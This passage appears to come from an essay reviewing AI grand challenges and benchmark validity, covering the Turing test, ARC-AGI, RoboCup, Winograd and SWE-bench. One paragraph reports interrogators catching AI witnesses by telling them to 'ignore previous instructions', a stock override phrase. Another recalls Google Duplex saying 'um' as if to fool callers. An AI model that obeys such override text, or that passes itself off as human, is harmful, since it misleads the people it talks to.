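When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human in nearly three out of four games. ELIZA's low score suggests that they weren't just guessing, since guessers would have chosen ELIZA half the time.

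The obvious objection is that GPT-4.5 passed because of its prompt, since without the persona of a slangy 19-year-old it was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. That seems a sound defence of the result, because the test measures whether a machine can pass, not who deserves the credit. But they concede that the models failed to seem human without guidance on how to do it, even when told that this was the task. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had.

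Because five minutes is short, the study included a replication with a 15-minute limit, in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the replication used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was of borderline statistical significance. The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% could reflect the extra time, the change of model or both, but interrogators still did no better than chance.

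It is less clear what the machines have shown by passing. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but in the five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk, and interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Interrogators who took a witness's lack of knowledge as evidence that it was human were right unusually often. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which has changed a good deal since 1950.

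Harder versions of the test remain. The interrogators were not experts, and they had no money riding on the answer. Feigenbaum proposed a version in which the human player is an elite scientist and the judge is a colleague from the same field, who can pose problems and ask for explanations. The machine would play in three fields and succeed if at least one of the three judges could not reliably pick it out. Chatting like a student for a quarter of an hour is almost no evidence about that. (Feigenbaum also believed that a machine would need a huge base of common-sense knowledge to pass the original test, of the kind that the Cyc project was having people encode by hand. Language models got there by learning from text instead.)

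Wellyanto and colleagues propose a version in which the machine must imitate a particular person to people who know that person. They built a system that imitates one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. When the system competed against friends who were also imitating the person, interrogators took the system for the real person in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the person, they chose the person in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, which could mean that the imitation is excellent or that there were too few rounds to show that interrogators could tell the difference.

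The standard Turing test has been solved, at least for short conversations with lay interrogators. Before then, the Stanford AI100 panel had already begun to doubt that passing it was a good goal. Its report recalls the public outcry over Google Duplex, which booked appointments by telephone and said "um" as if to fool the person at the other end. The panel suggested nearly the opposite challenge, which is to build a machine that talks fluently with people without being mistaken for a human.

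### Go

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. As in chess, the result needed no interpretation. The methods that worked in chess had not been enough for Go, because each turn offers far more possible moves and because it is hard to write rules for judging who is ahead. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to judge positions. DeepMind trained these networks first on human games and then on games the program played against itself.

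### Robot football

RoboCup, an international robotics competition that began in 1997, has the most specific goal of the open challenges here. *RoboCup 2014 Humanoid League* describes the goal as having a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots beat the latest World Cup winners, under FIFA's official rules, by the middle of the century.

On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, two full teams of humanoid robots played each other for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0. According to Electronics For You, the robots were 95 centimetres tall and the pitch was scaled down to suit them. DFKI, the German AI research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen, reports that the match lasted one half. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) is therefore generous in calling it a "full-sized soccer game".

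Other matches that summer were also far from World Cup conditions. DFKI reports that the pitches at an August tournament in Beijing measured 22 by 14 metres, much larger than at earlier RoboCup events, and that each half lasted ten minutes in one of the two competitions. A standard World Cup pitch is 105 by 68 metres, about 23 times the area.

None of these matches was against people, so they don't measure how robots compare with human players, which is what the challenge is about. RoboCup has for years held matches between a winning robot team and humans. In the 2019 match in Sydney the humans were researchers, and AI100 says that in such matches the people still dominated but the best robots could "occasionally score". In The Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*, the founder of Booster Robotics puts the play of humanoid robots in mid-2025 at the level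 of five- and six-year-old children. He sells the robots, so he had little reason to understate their ability. The robots moved at up to one metre per second, whereas a professional footballer can sprint at more than eight. A year later, the experts cited in Global Times' *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (2026) thought that progress had sped up dramatically but that robots still lagged far behind human players.

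Progress has sped up partly because teams no longer have to build their own robots. Both teams in the Incheon match used machines from Booster Robotics (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*). Global Times reports the company's view that teams used to spend much of their effort on mechanical design and basic movement, and can now work on perception, quick decisions and teamwork. The claim is plausible, though Booster has an interest in making it. B-Human learned its passing strategies by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and error, and a team can do much of that training in simulation.

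The challenge of building robots that can beat a World Cup team is still open, and with 24 years left it is too early to call it a failure. Steady improvement from one robot tournament to the next would be weak evidence of when robots will win, because they have to match professional players in running speed, stamina and body size as well as intelligence. The players would also have to be willing to tackle the robots.

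### The AI Scientist

Hiroaki Kitano's challenge calls for an AI system that can make Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050, doing its research autonomously. According to his list of requirements, quoted by AI100, the system must choose research goals, design experiments and collect data, notice when it has found something significant, and explain both the finding and why it matters. In February 2020, a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposed a global initiative to build such a system.

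A Nobel Prize alone would not show that the challenge had been met, because the AI must also work autonomously. Two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, but people chose the problem and built the program specifically to solve it. Autonomy is the harder requirement to judge, and most of the recent disputes are about it.

OpenAI claimed on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026) the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. So even if one accepts the claim in full, which rests on OpenAI's own measurements, it leaves out the first item on Kitano's list. The intern also needs supervision: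 Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools as it goes.)

A small independent study gives a better idea of how agents perform alone. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers is a tiny sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the agents could write and run the code, so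 they probably failed because they lacked judgement about which results were worth having.

Credit for one discovery in biology is disputed. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude may have contributed to the work without being the one that noticed the discovery, and noticing is on Kitano's list. Outsiders will often find such cases difficult to settle, because a system that works through conversations with scientists picks up their ideas.

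The strongest evidence for an AI scientist comes from mathematics. The Riemann proof is surely at the level Kitano had in mind, but people provided the question and the approach, and it required no experiment. AI systems can now do some of the hardest reasoning in science when people give them the question. The challenge as a whole is open because nobody has shown one system doing the entire job.

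### Generalisation

Generalisation is the ability to apply what one has learned to a new task. AI100 observed in 2021 that models needed enormous amounts of data, whereas people can learn from a few examples and by analogy. The panel thought that robust generalisation would probably require combining statistical learning with symbolic reasoning, the older approach based on logic.

The best-known attempt to turn this vision into a challenge is ARC-AGI, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers should not help much. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder for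 machines to find. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

Scores on these tests have risen fast. Language models did poorly on the first version for years, but by 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on it. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, people could solve all of its games, while the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

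The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that feeds a model the test, manages its memory and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text a model can take into account at one time. A long game produces a lot of text, and a model that loses track of what it tried earlier will repeat its mistakes, so better memory is a plausible reason for the 37-point gap.

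Only the 62.7% score allows a fair comparison between Astra and Claude Opus 5. But someone asking whether any AI system can learn unfamiliar games could reasonably use the 99.9%, since nobody would make a human player forget the first half of the game. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra has general intelligence.

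Either score is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have seen, but weaker evidence that generalisation is solved. Developers knew for months what kind of game to expect and could have trained their models on similar ones, so a new game of this type is less novel than a new kind of task. The result also casts some doubt on the panel's guess about symbolic reasoning, because nobody had to rebuild AI around logic to achieve it. However, a language model that writes and runs its own programs arguably already combines the two approaches.

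### Causality

A system that is good at finding patterns can still be wrong about causes. Suppose hospital records show more deaths among patients who took a drug. The drug may be dangerous, or doctors may have given it only to the sickest patients. The records are equally useful for predicting deaths in both cases, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to know which explanation is true.

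The AI100 panel, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, found that the models of 2021 were poor at causal reasoning, both in predicting what a new intervention would change and in working out how things would have gone under different conditions. The panel left open whether a system could learn good causal models from text alone, without acting in the world.

This is hard to test with questions, because a language model can give the right answer about smoking and cancer from what it has read, without being able to discover a cause for itself. A better test would hide an unfamiliar mechanism and let the system experiment. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close, since the player learns the rules by acting and watching what changes. Astra's scores suggest that current systems can do this when the world is small and responds at once. The hospital problem is much harder. A player in a game chooses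 its own moves, whereas in the hospital records the doctors' choices are mixed up with the effects of the drug, which may take years to appear.

Causality therefore remains open in the weak sense that nobody has defined what would count as solving it. The panel's description of what models lack is probably out of date for simple, responsive settings but may well still hold for messy ones.

### Which challenges fell first

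Chess and Go fit the pattern that AI solves challenges with fixed rules and automatic scoring and leaves the rest open. The whole set of challenges, including the accident-avoiding car from Reddy's list, fits it less well.

| Challenge | What decides success | Are attempts quick and cheap? | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules of the game | Yes | Solved |
| Go | Rules of the game | Yes | Solved |
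| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules of the games | Yes | Nearly solved with one harness |
| Turing test | Human judges | Fairly | Passed in its short form |
| Robot football | Rules of the game | No | Open |
| Accident-avoiding car | Public records of deaths | No | Open |
| AI Scientist | Other scientists | No | Open |

The time and effort each attempt takes are a better explanation for which challenges have been solved than how easily success can be measured. Robot football has fixed rules and a clear score, and road deaths are easy to count, yet both challenges are open, while machines have passed the Turing test, which depends entirely on human judgement. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times, but a robot that falls over has to get up before it can try again, and a scientific experiment can take months. The Riemann proof also fits this explanation, because Lean checks proofs quickly. However, explaining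 the results by the effort per attempt is easier now that they are known, and seven cases can't rule out other explanations. Football and driving also need bodies, which may be the real difficulty.

Part of the pattern would appear whatever AI could do. Nobody can declare generalisation or causality solved, because neither has a set criterion for success. ARC-AGI provided one for generalisation, but each time systems came close to meeting it, its designers released a new version with tasks that were still easy for people but not for machines. That is a sensible way to run a test, but it ensures that the newest version looks unsolved for a while. RoboCup and the AI Scientist both have a target date of 2050, so the fact that they are still open in 2026 is little evidence that researchers have neglected them.

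The Turing test is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that AI advances only where researchers have a score to improve. GPT-4.5, a general-purpose model trained mainly to predict text, passed after researchers tried a handful of personas on it. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) later turned 557 pairs of conversations from the experiments into a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell the human from the machine. In this case, at least, progress on things developers could measure carried over to something they had not been measuring.

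## Does a solved benchmark mean a solved problem?

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, apparently without special training for it. But developers normally know a benchmark in advance and work to raise their scores on it. Then they or others cite the score as evidence of a much broader ability, such as seeing, understanding language or programming. Whether that is reasonable depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability people use it to measure.

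### From a score to an ability

Psychologists have long had to justify the conclusions they draw from intelligence tests, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply their methods to AI. They split the inference from score to ability into steps and list the assumptions behind each one. Their main example is ImageNet, where the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. To conclude that computers had become that much better at classifying images, one has to infer three things:

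- The systems would make about as few errors on new photographs from the same source. This holds if the test photographs had no influence on the systems, are a random sample from the source, and are numerous enough for luck to average out.
- The systems would do about as well on other image-classification tests, with different photographs and different scoring rules.
- Doing well on such tests amounts to being good at image classification. For this, the categories must cover the task, the photographs must cover each category, and the scoring rule must reward the right answers.

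Only the first inference is statistical. If its assumptions hold, the error rate on the test approaches the system's true error rate as the test gets larger, and researchers can calculate how far off it is likely to be. The other two inferences need evidence from other tests and an argument about what the task is.

ImageNet's scoring rule can rank a worse answer above a better one. Each photograph has one official label, but about 20% of them have several plausible ones, so a system gets five guesses and is marked right if any of them matches the official label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks. A system that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, and the mailbox and street sign next to the dog gets nothing, though its guesses plainly describe the picture better.

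### Can a test cover everything?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argued that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that tickle, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

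GLUE is a set of language tasks that researchers used from 2018 as a measure of general language understanding. Its creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30 and chose among them largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. They had no theory of what language understanding consists of, and the tasks they chose don't properly cover negation, for example. ImageNet's categories came from an English word database, and about 45% of its photographs came from the United States, compared with roughly 1% each from China and India.

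The argument seems right if it is about sampling, but not if it is only about size, since every exam is finite. A poll of a thousand people can tell us a lot about a country because the country has a definite population to sample from. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that involve vision, so nobody can draw a random sample of them, and a bigger dataset would not fix that. This also explains why Raji and colleagues don't object to benchmarks for well-defined tasks, such as the early speech recognition tests. They object when people treat a score as a measure of something with no clear boundary, and for broad abilities they recommend other methods, such as tests for particular weaknesses.

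Defenders of ImageNet have good evidence that its scores mean something outside ImageNet. Researchers had been tuning their systems to the same test photographs for years, so the systems might have been good at those photographs and little else. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test with new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new test, but their ranking stayed the same. The gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the gap should not have shrunk over time, so Recht's team blamed subtle differences between the two sets of photographs.

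Later work supports this. Six learning methods that had raised scores on ImageNet brought similar gains when Salaudeen and Hardt used them to train models on a quite different collection of images. Absolute scores are much more fragile and can drop sharply when images are slightly corrupted.

So the ranking on ImageNet was a fairly good guide to which methods work better, which is mostly what engineers wanted from it. The replication does not support the claim that computers misclassify only 3.57% of images, because the error rate depends on which images are tested. A stable ranking also doesn't show whether the best system is good enough to use. If every system did badly on photographs from India, the ranking could still stay the same across tests.

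### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a more worrying case, because its designers thought hard about what it would measure. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." People take "it" to mean the trophy, but if the last word is changed to "small", they take it to mean the suitcase. The grammar is the same, so it seemed that a program would have to know something about objects and containers to tell which was meant.

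Every question came from a pair like this. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for writing the pairs, which were meant to exclude shortcuts. The rules disallowed a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. They also disallowed one about a racing car that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. The test used one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so any trick that ignored the changed word would be right only half the time, while people are right about 95% of the time.

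Some researchers doubted from the start that this would work. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, who composed most of the pairs, that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy expected that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. The doubters looked wrong for several years, and at a contest in 2016 the best of six programs got only 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5%, and by November another team had reached 90.1%.

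Both teams used language models. One common method is to replace "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and see which version the model gives a higher probability. The most accurate systems also had extra training on sentences of the same type. For the 90.1% result, the team had paid online workers to write about 44,000 such sentences, a collection called WinoGrande.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model trained in this way was using common sense. First they gave it a point only if it got both sentences of a pair right. Then they made the questions unanswerable, either by deleting the two nouns from the sentence or by keeping only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

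| What the model saw | Winograd, single sentences | Winograd, both of a pair | WinoGrande, single sentences | WinoGrande, both of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Sentence without the two nouns | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The drop from 89.7% of sentences to 79.4% of pairs is less damning than it looks, since a model that made its errors independently would lose about as much. But the share of pairs the model failed (20.6%) is twice the share of sentences it got wrong (10.3%), so it must have got exactly one sentence wrong in each failed pair. That means it chose the same noun both times, so in about a fifth of the pairs, changing the word that decides the correct answer had no effect on the model's choice.

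The scores on broken sentences are stronger evidence. Nobody can work out from "because it is too large" what is too large, so a score of 64.9% means that the sentences contain clues that have nothing to do with reasoning about objects. Elazar and colleagues also used a stricter method to test several models without the extra training, and these did no better than chance. They conclude that the models owed most of their success to the training sentences. The text used to train GPT-3, a larger model from 2020, also included some of the Winograd questions, a problem known as contamination.

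Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the Winograd Schema Challenge, concluded that it was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but failed as a test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so. They suspect that any test made of many small questions of one type will have this weakness, because somebody can collect similar questions and train a model on them. Longer tasks with free-form answers would be harder to game but also much harder to score.

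Their examples of machines lacking common sense date from 2022, and Elazar's results are about models that are now small and old. Neither is much evidence about the systems of 2026, so they don't show that current models rely only on tricks. But the models of 2019 passed a carefully designed test of an ability they mostly lacked, and nobody could have told this from the score alone.

### SWE-bench

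One way to avoid artificial questions is to take tasks from real work. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of the report and the project's code as it was at the time, and has to change the code. The benchmark then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The solution counts only if all the tests pass.

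In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. The following year OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 that seemed fair, a set called SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The 1.96% and 80.9% scores come from different sets of problems, but the improvement is still very large.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It judged 59.4% of them to be seriously flawed. In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name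 fails. In another, the tests check three bug fixes that the original programmer made at once, but the description covers only one of them.

Because of these flaws, about 82 of the 500 problems are extremely difficult or impossible to pass by following the description. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score around 84%. By that estimate, 80.9% was already close to the maximum.

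OpenAI found that the leading models had seen some of the answers in training, which can raise their scores. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. Given only one problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the details of the fix, down to the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the description.

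This shows that contamination exists, but OpenAI does not estimate how much it raises the models' scores. The projects were also public in 2023, when the best model solved hardly anything, so exposure to the answers is unlikely to explain most of the rise. It could easily explain the last few points, which are the ones companies advertise. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research organisation reports its own runs of the test, is now labelled "Flawed".

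OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then described a second audit, in which AI agents and a human researcher judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

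Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete solutions. Excluding those, about a quarter of the set should still be nearly unsolvable for a model that simply follows the description, which doesn't fit well with a score of 80.3%. The models may be good at guessing what a hidden test will check, they may remember some solutions, or the reviewers may have been too strict. OpenAI found contamination in this set as well, though much less of it.

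OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, which is a reason to be a little wary when it declares one obsolete. Its audit of the Verified set also covered only problems that o3 often failed, which are likely to include ones with overly strict tests. It could have missed many problems whose tests are too lenient and make models look better than they are.

Even a perfect set of tests would leave out part of the job. A project's maintainers also care whether a change is readable and fits with the rest of the code. Maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length before it is merged, whereas the model gets a single description and cannot ask questions.

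Comparing benchmark scores with the software programmers release is a rougher but broader check. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match either. Because 180% is an upper figure, the typical gap is probably smaller. The study did not test SWE-bench, and it doesn't show that the additional code is bad. A more likely explanation is that writing code was only one of the things holding up a release. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes and find users, and we can learn very little about any of that from a high score on isolated bug fixes.

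### Saturation and replacement

SWE-bench saturated quickly, which is typical. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied how common this is, using 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results. They had enough data to follow the best score over time on 654 of these. Many benchmarks have more than one performance measure, so this produced 1,079 curves, which a program sorted by shape. The score grew steadily in 460, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed nearly flat before jumping in 241.

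About 35% of the curves levelled off early, but researchers hadn't necessarily solved those problems. A curve also goes flat when nobody can improve on the best method or when people lose interest. The data are also patchy. Ott and colleagues estimate that the website had only about a third of the record-setting results, and half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time.

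*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether 60 language model benchmarks can still distinguish between their top five models. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the first and fifth scores divided by the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions. The index is 1 when the models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classifies as high or very high saturation.

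That number depends a good deal on how they calculate uncertainty. They use the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 500 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. Their method treats this as a test of about 22 questions, which gives an index of 0.96. Using all 500 questions would give 0.36, which they would call moderate. When they checked their results using the full question counts, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar. I therefore trust their comparisons between benchmarks more than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

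Some of their other findings are also weaker than they first appear:

- Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but the formula partly guarantees this, because more questions mean less uncertainty.
- The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, although age was one of the more consistent predictors in a model that included other factors.
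- Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, however, which is too few to show much.

A benchmark can saturate because the problem is solved. The best systems now read about 99.87% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, so it is fair to call reading single, neatly cropped digits a solved problem. Akhtar and colleagues say more generally that if a benchmark is valid, top scores near its ceiling may mean that systems have mastered the task. Their index can't identify those cases because it measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, and five models can also be tied at 40%.

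Researchers usually replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, as happened with ARC-AGI. SuperGLUE followed GLUE, WinoGrande followed the Winograd sentences, and SWE-bench Pro followed Verified. Scores on the new benchmark start low, which can mean that the earlier success was an illusion, as it was with the Winograd sentences, or just that the new test is harder. To find out whether the old score was real, someone has to write new questions of the old difficulty, as Recht's team did for ImageNet. Researchers probably have less incentive to do this, since a good result only confirms what people already believed, while a harder benchmark lets everyone compete for a new record.

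## Do benchmarks decide what researchers work on?

A record score on a well-known benchmark can get a paper published, so benchmarks almost certainly have some effect on what researchers do. It is less clear how large the effect is, and whether benchmarks influence which problems researchers choose or only which datasets and methods they use. An experiment could settle this by publishing benchmarks for some problems, picked at random, but not for similar ones, and then tracking which problems researchers work on. Nobody seems to have done that. Existing studies mostly count papers, datasets and test questions, which can show that research is concentrated but not why.

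### Concentration on a few datasets

The largest count of dataset use is *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Koch, Denton and colleagues, which covers 26,691 papers listed on Papers With Code. It sorts the papers into 133 "task communities", such as facial recognition and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or not), and counts how often each community used each dataset. It measures how unequal these counts are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The coefficient is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally often and 1 if it uses only one of them.

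Suppose a community uses one dataset 37 times and three others once each. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two datasets' usage counts, divided by twice the average count. Four datasets make 16 ordered pairs, including each dataset paired with itself. The counts differ by 36 in six of these pairs and are equal in the other ten, so the average difference is 216/16, or 13.5. The average count is 10, so the coefficient is 13.5/20, or 0.675. With four datasets, this formula gives at most 0.75, even if one dataset gets all the use, so Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets. Multiplying 0.675 by 4/3 gives 0.90.

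In 2020 the median community had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. Koch and colleagues compare this with income coefficients of about 0.25 in Slovenia, 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country on the World Bank's list. After controlling for community size and age, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language research, where even its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

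The Gini coefficient can rise even when researchers are not crowding onto fewer datasets. If a community uses ten datasets ten times each, the coefficient is 0. If its members then create 90 new datasets and use each one once, the coefficient rises to 0.43, although the ten old datasets' share of use falls from 100% to about half. Something like this may have happened, since Koch and colleagues find that communities kept creating datasets that few people adopted. They report that the trend largely holds under other measures of concentration, so it is probably not just an artefact. Still, the share of papers that use the few most popular datasets would be easier to interpret than the coefficient.

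They also found that communities often test their systems on datasets made for some other task. This table gives the median community in each area:

| Area | Dataset use that is borrowed from other tasks | Datasets made for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All communities | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The typical research community mostly uses datasets made by other communities, even though it makes most of its own datasets. Image generation is an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers used a dataset designed for that task. Many of the others used datasets made for recognising objects, such as ImageNet.

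Koch and colleagues worry that datasets borrowed from other tasks may fit a new one badly. But the borrowing is also some evidence that benchmarks don't decide which problems people take up. A large community formed around image generation when hardly anyone used a test designed for it. Its members apparently chose the problem first and then looked for a convenient dataset. The dataset may have had a smaller effect, on which images they learned to generate.

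Just twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. The researchers told AIhub that there were about 400 institutions in total. The count excludes CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image collections, for technical reasons. If they were included, seven institutions would account for more than half of the uses. In facial recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and these four accounted for about a third of the use.

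A funder that wants better facial recognition might well release a dataset to attract researchers to the problem. Koch and colleagues say that evidence on whether institutions use benchmarks to shape the field's agenda is "beyond the scope of this paper". Their method could not provide it, because it examines dataset use within existing research communities. They can show that facial recognition researchers rely on a handful of datasets, but not why so many people work on facial recognition.

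### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis for the whole field, and its data, from 2015 to 2020, end before language models became the usual way to do most of these tasks. Because one model can now translate, summarise and write code, "task communities" may no longer be the right thing to count.

A newer study of a small subfield, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 152 papers on large models trained on satellite images, which people adapt to uses like mapping crops or floods. It found a Gini coefficient of 0.51, stable since 2023. That is not far below the older study's median of 0.60, but the problem it describes is nearly the opposite, with evaluations scattered across many benchmarks. The 152 papers used 401 benchmarks, and the three most popular made up only 10.6%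 of evaluations. About a third of the papers (50 of the 143 that could be compared) used none of the ten most popular. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

A field in which everyone uses the same few tests can therefore have the same coefficient as one in which hardly anyone does. The satellite papers also suggest that benchmarks do not automatically dominate a field. Satellite research has plenty of benchmarks, but none is popular enough that researchers have to compete on it. Researchers mostly pick their own tests instead, and Corley and colleagues think this has left nobody able to say which model is best.

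The other recent measurement covers neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way nerve cells signal. *LAND* (2026) reports a "relatively high" Gini coefficient for citations between papers that introduce datasets in this field. Most of these papers cite only one other dataset. This may show that people who make datasets don't read each other's work, which is a problem, but it is weak evidence of how other researchers choose what to study.

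### Tests for AI agents

If benchmarks steer research, it matters which activities they cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. Many are near-duplicates, so the researchers sampled from the larger benchmarks, which left 10,288. They had GPT-5 match each task to the kinds of work and skills listed in O*NET, a US government database that covers 1,016 occupations. People who checked a small sample of the matches agreed with about 90% of them. Another language model estimated how much of each occupation can be done on a computer.

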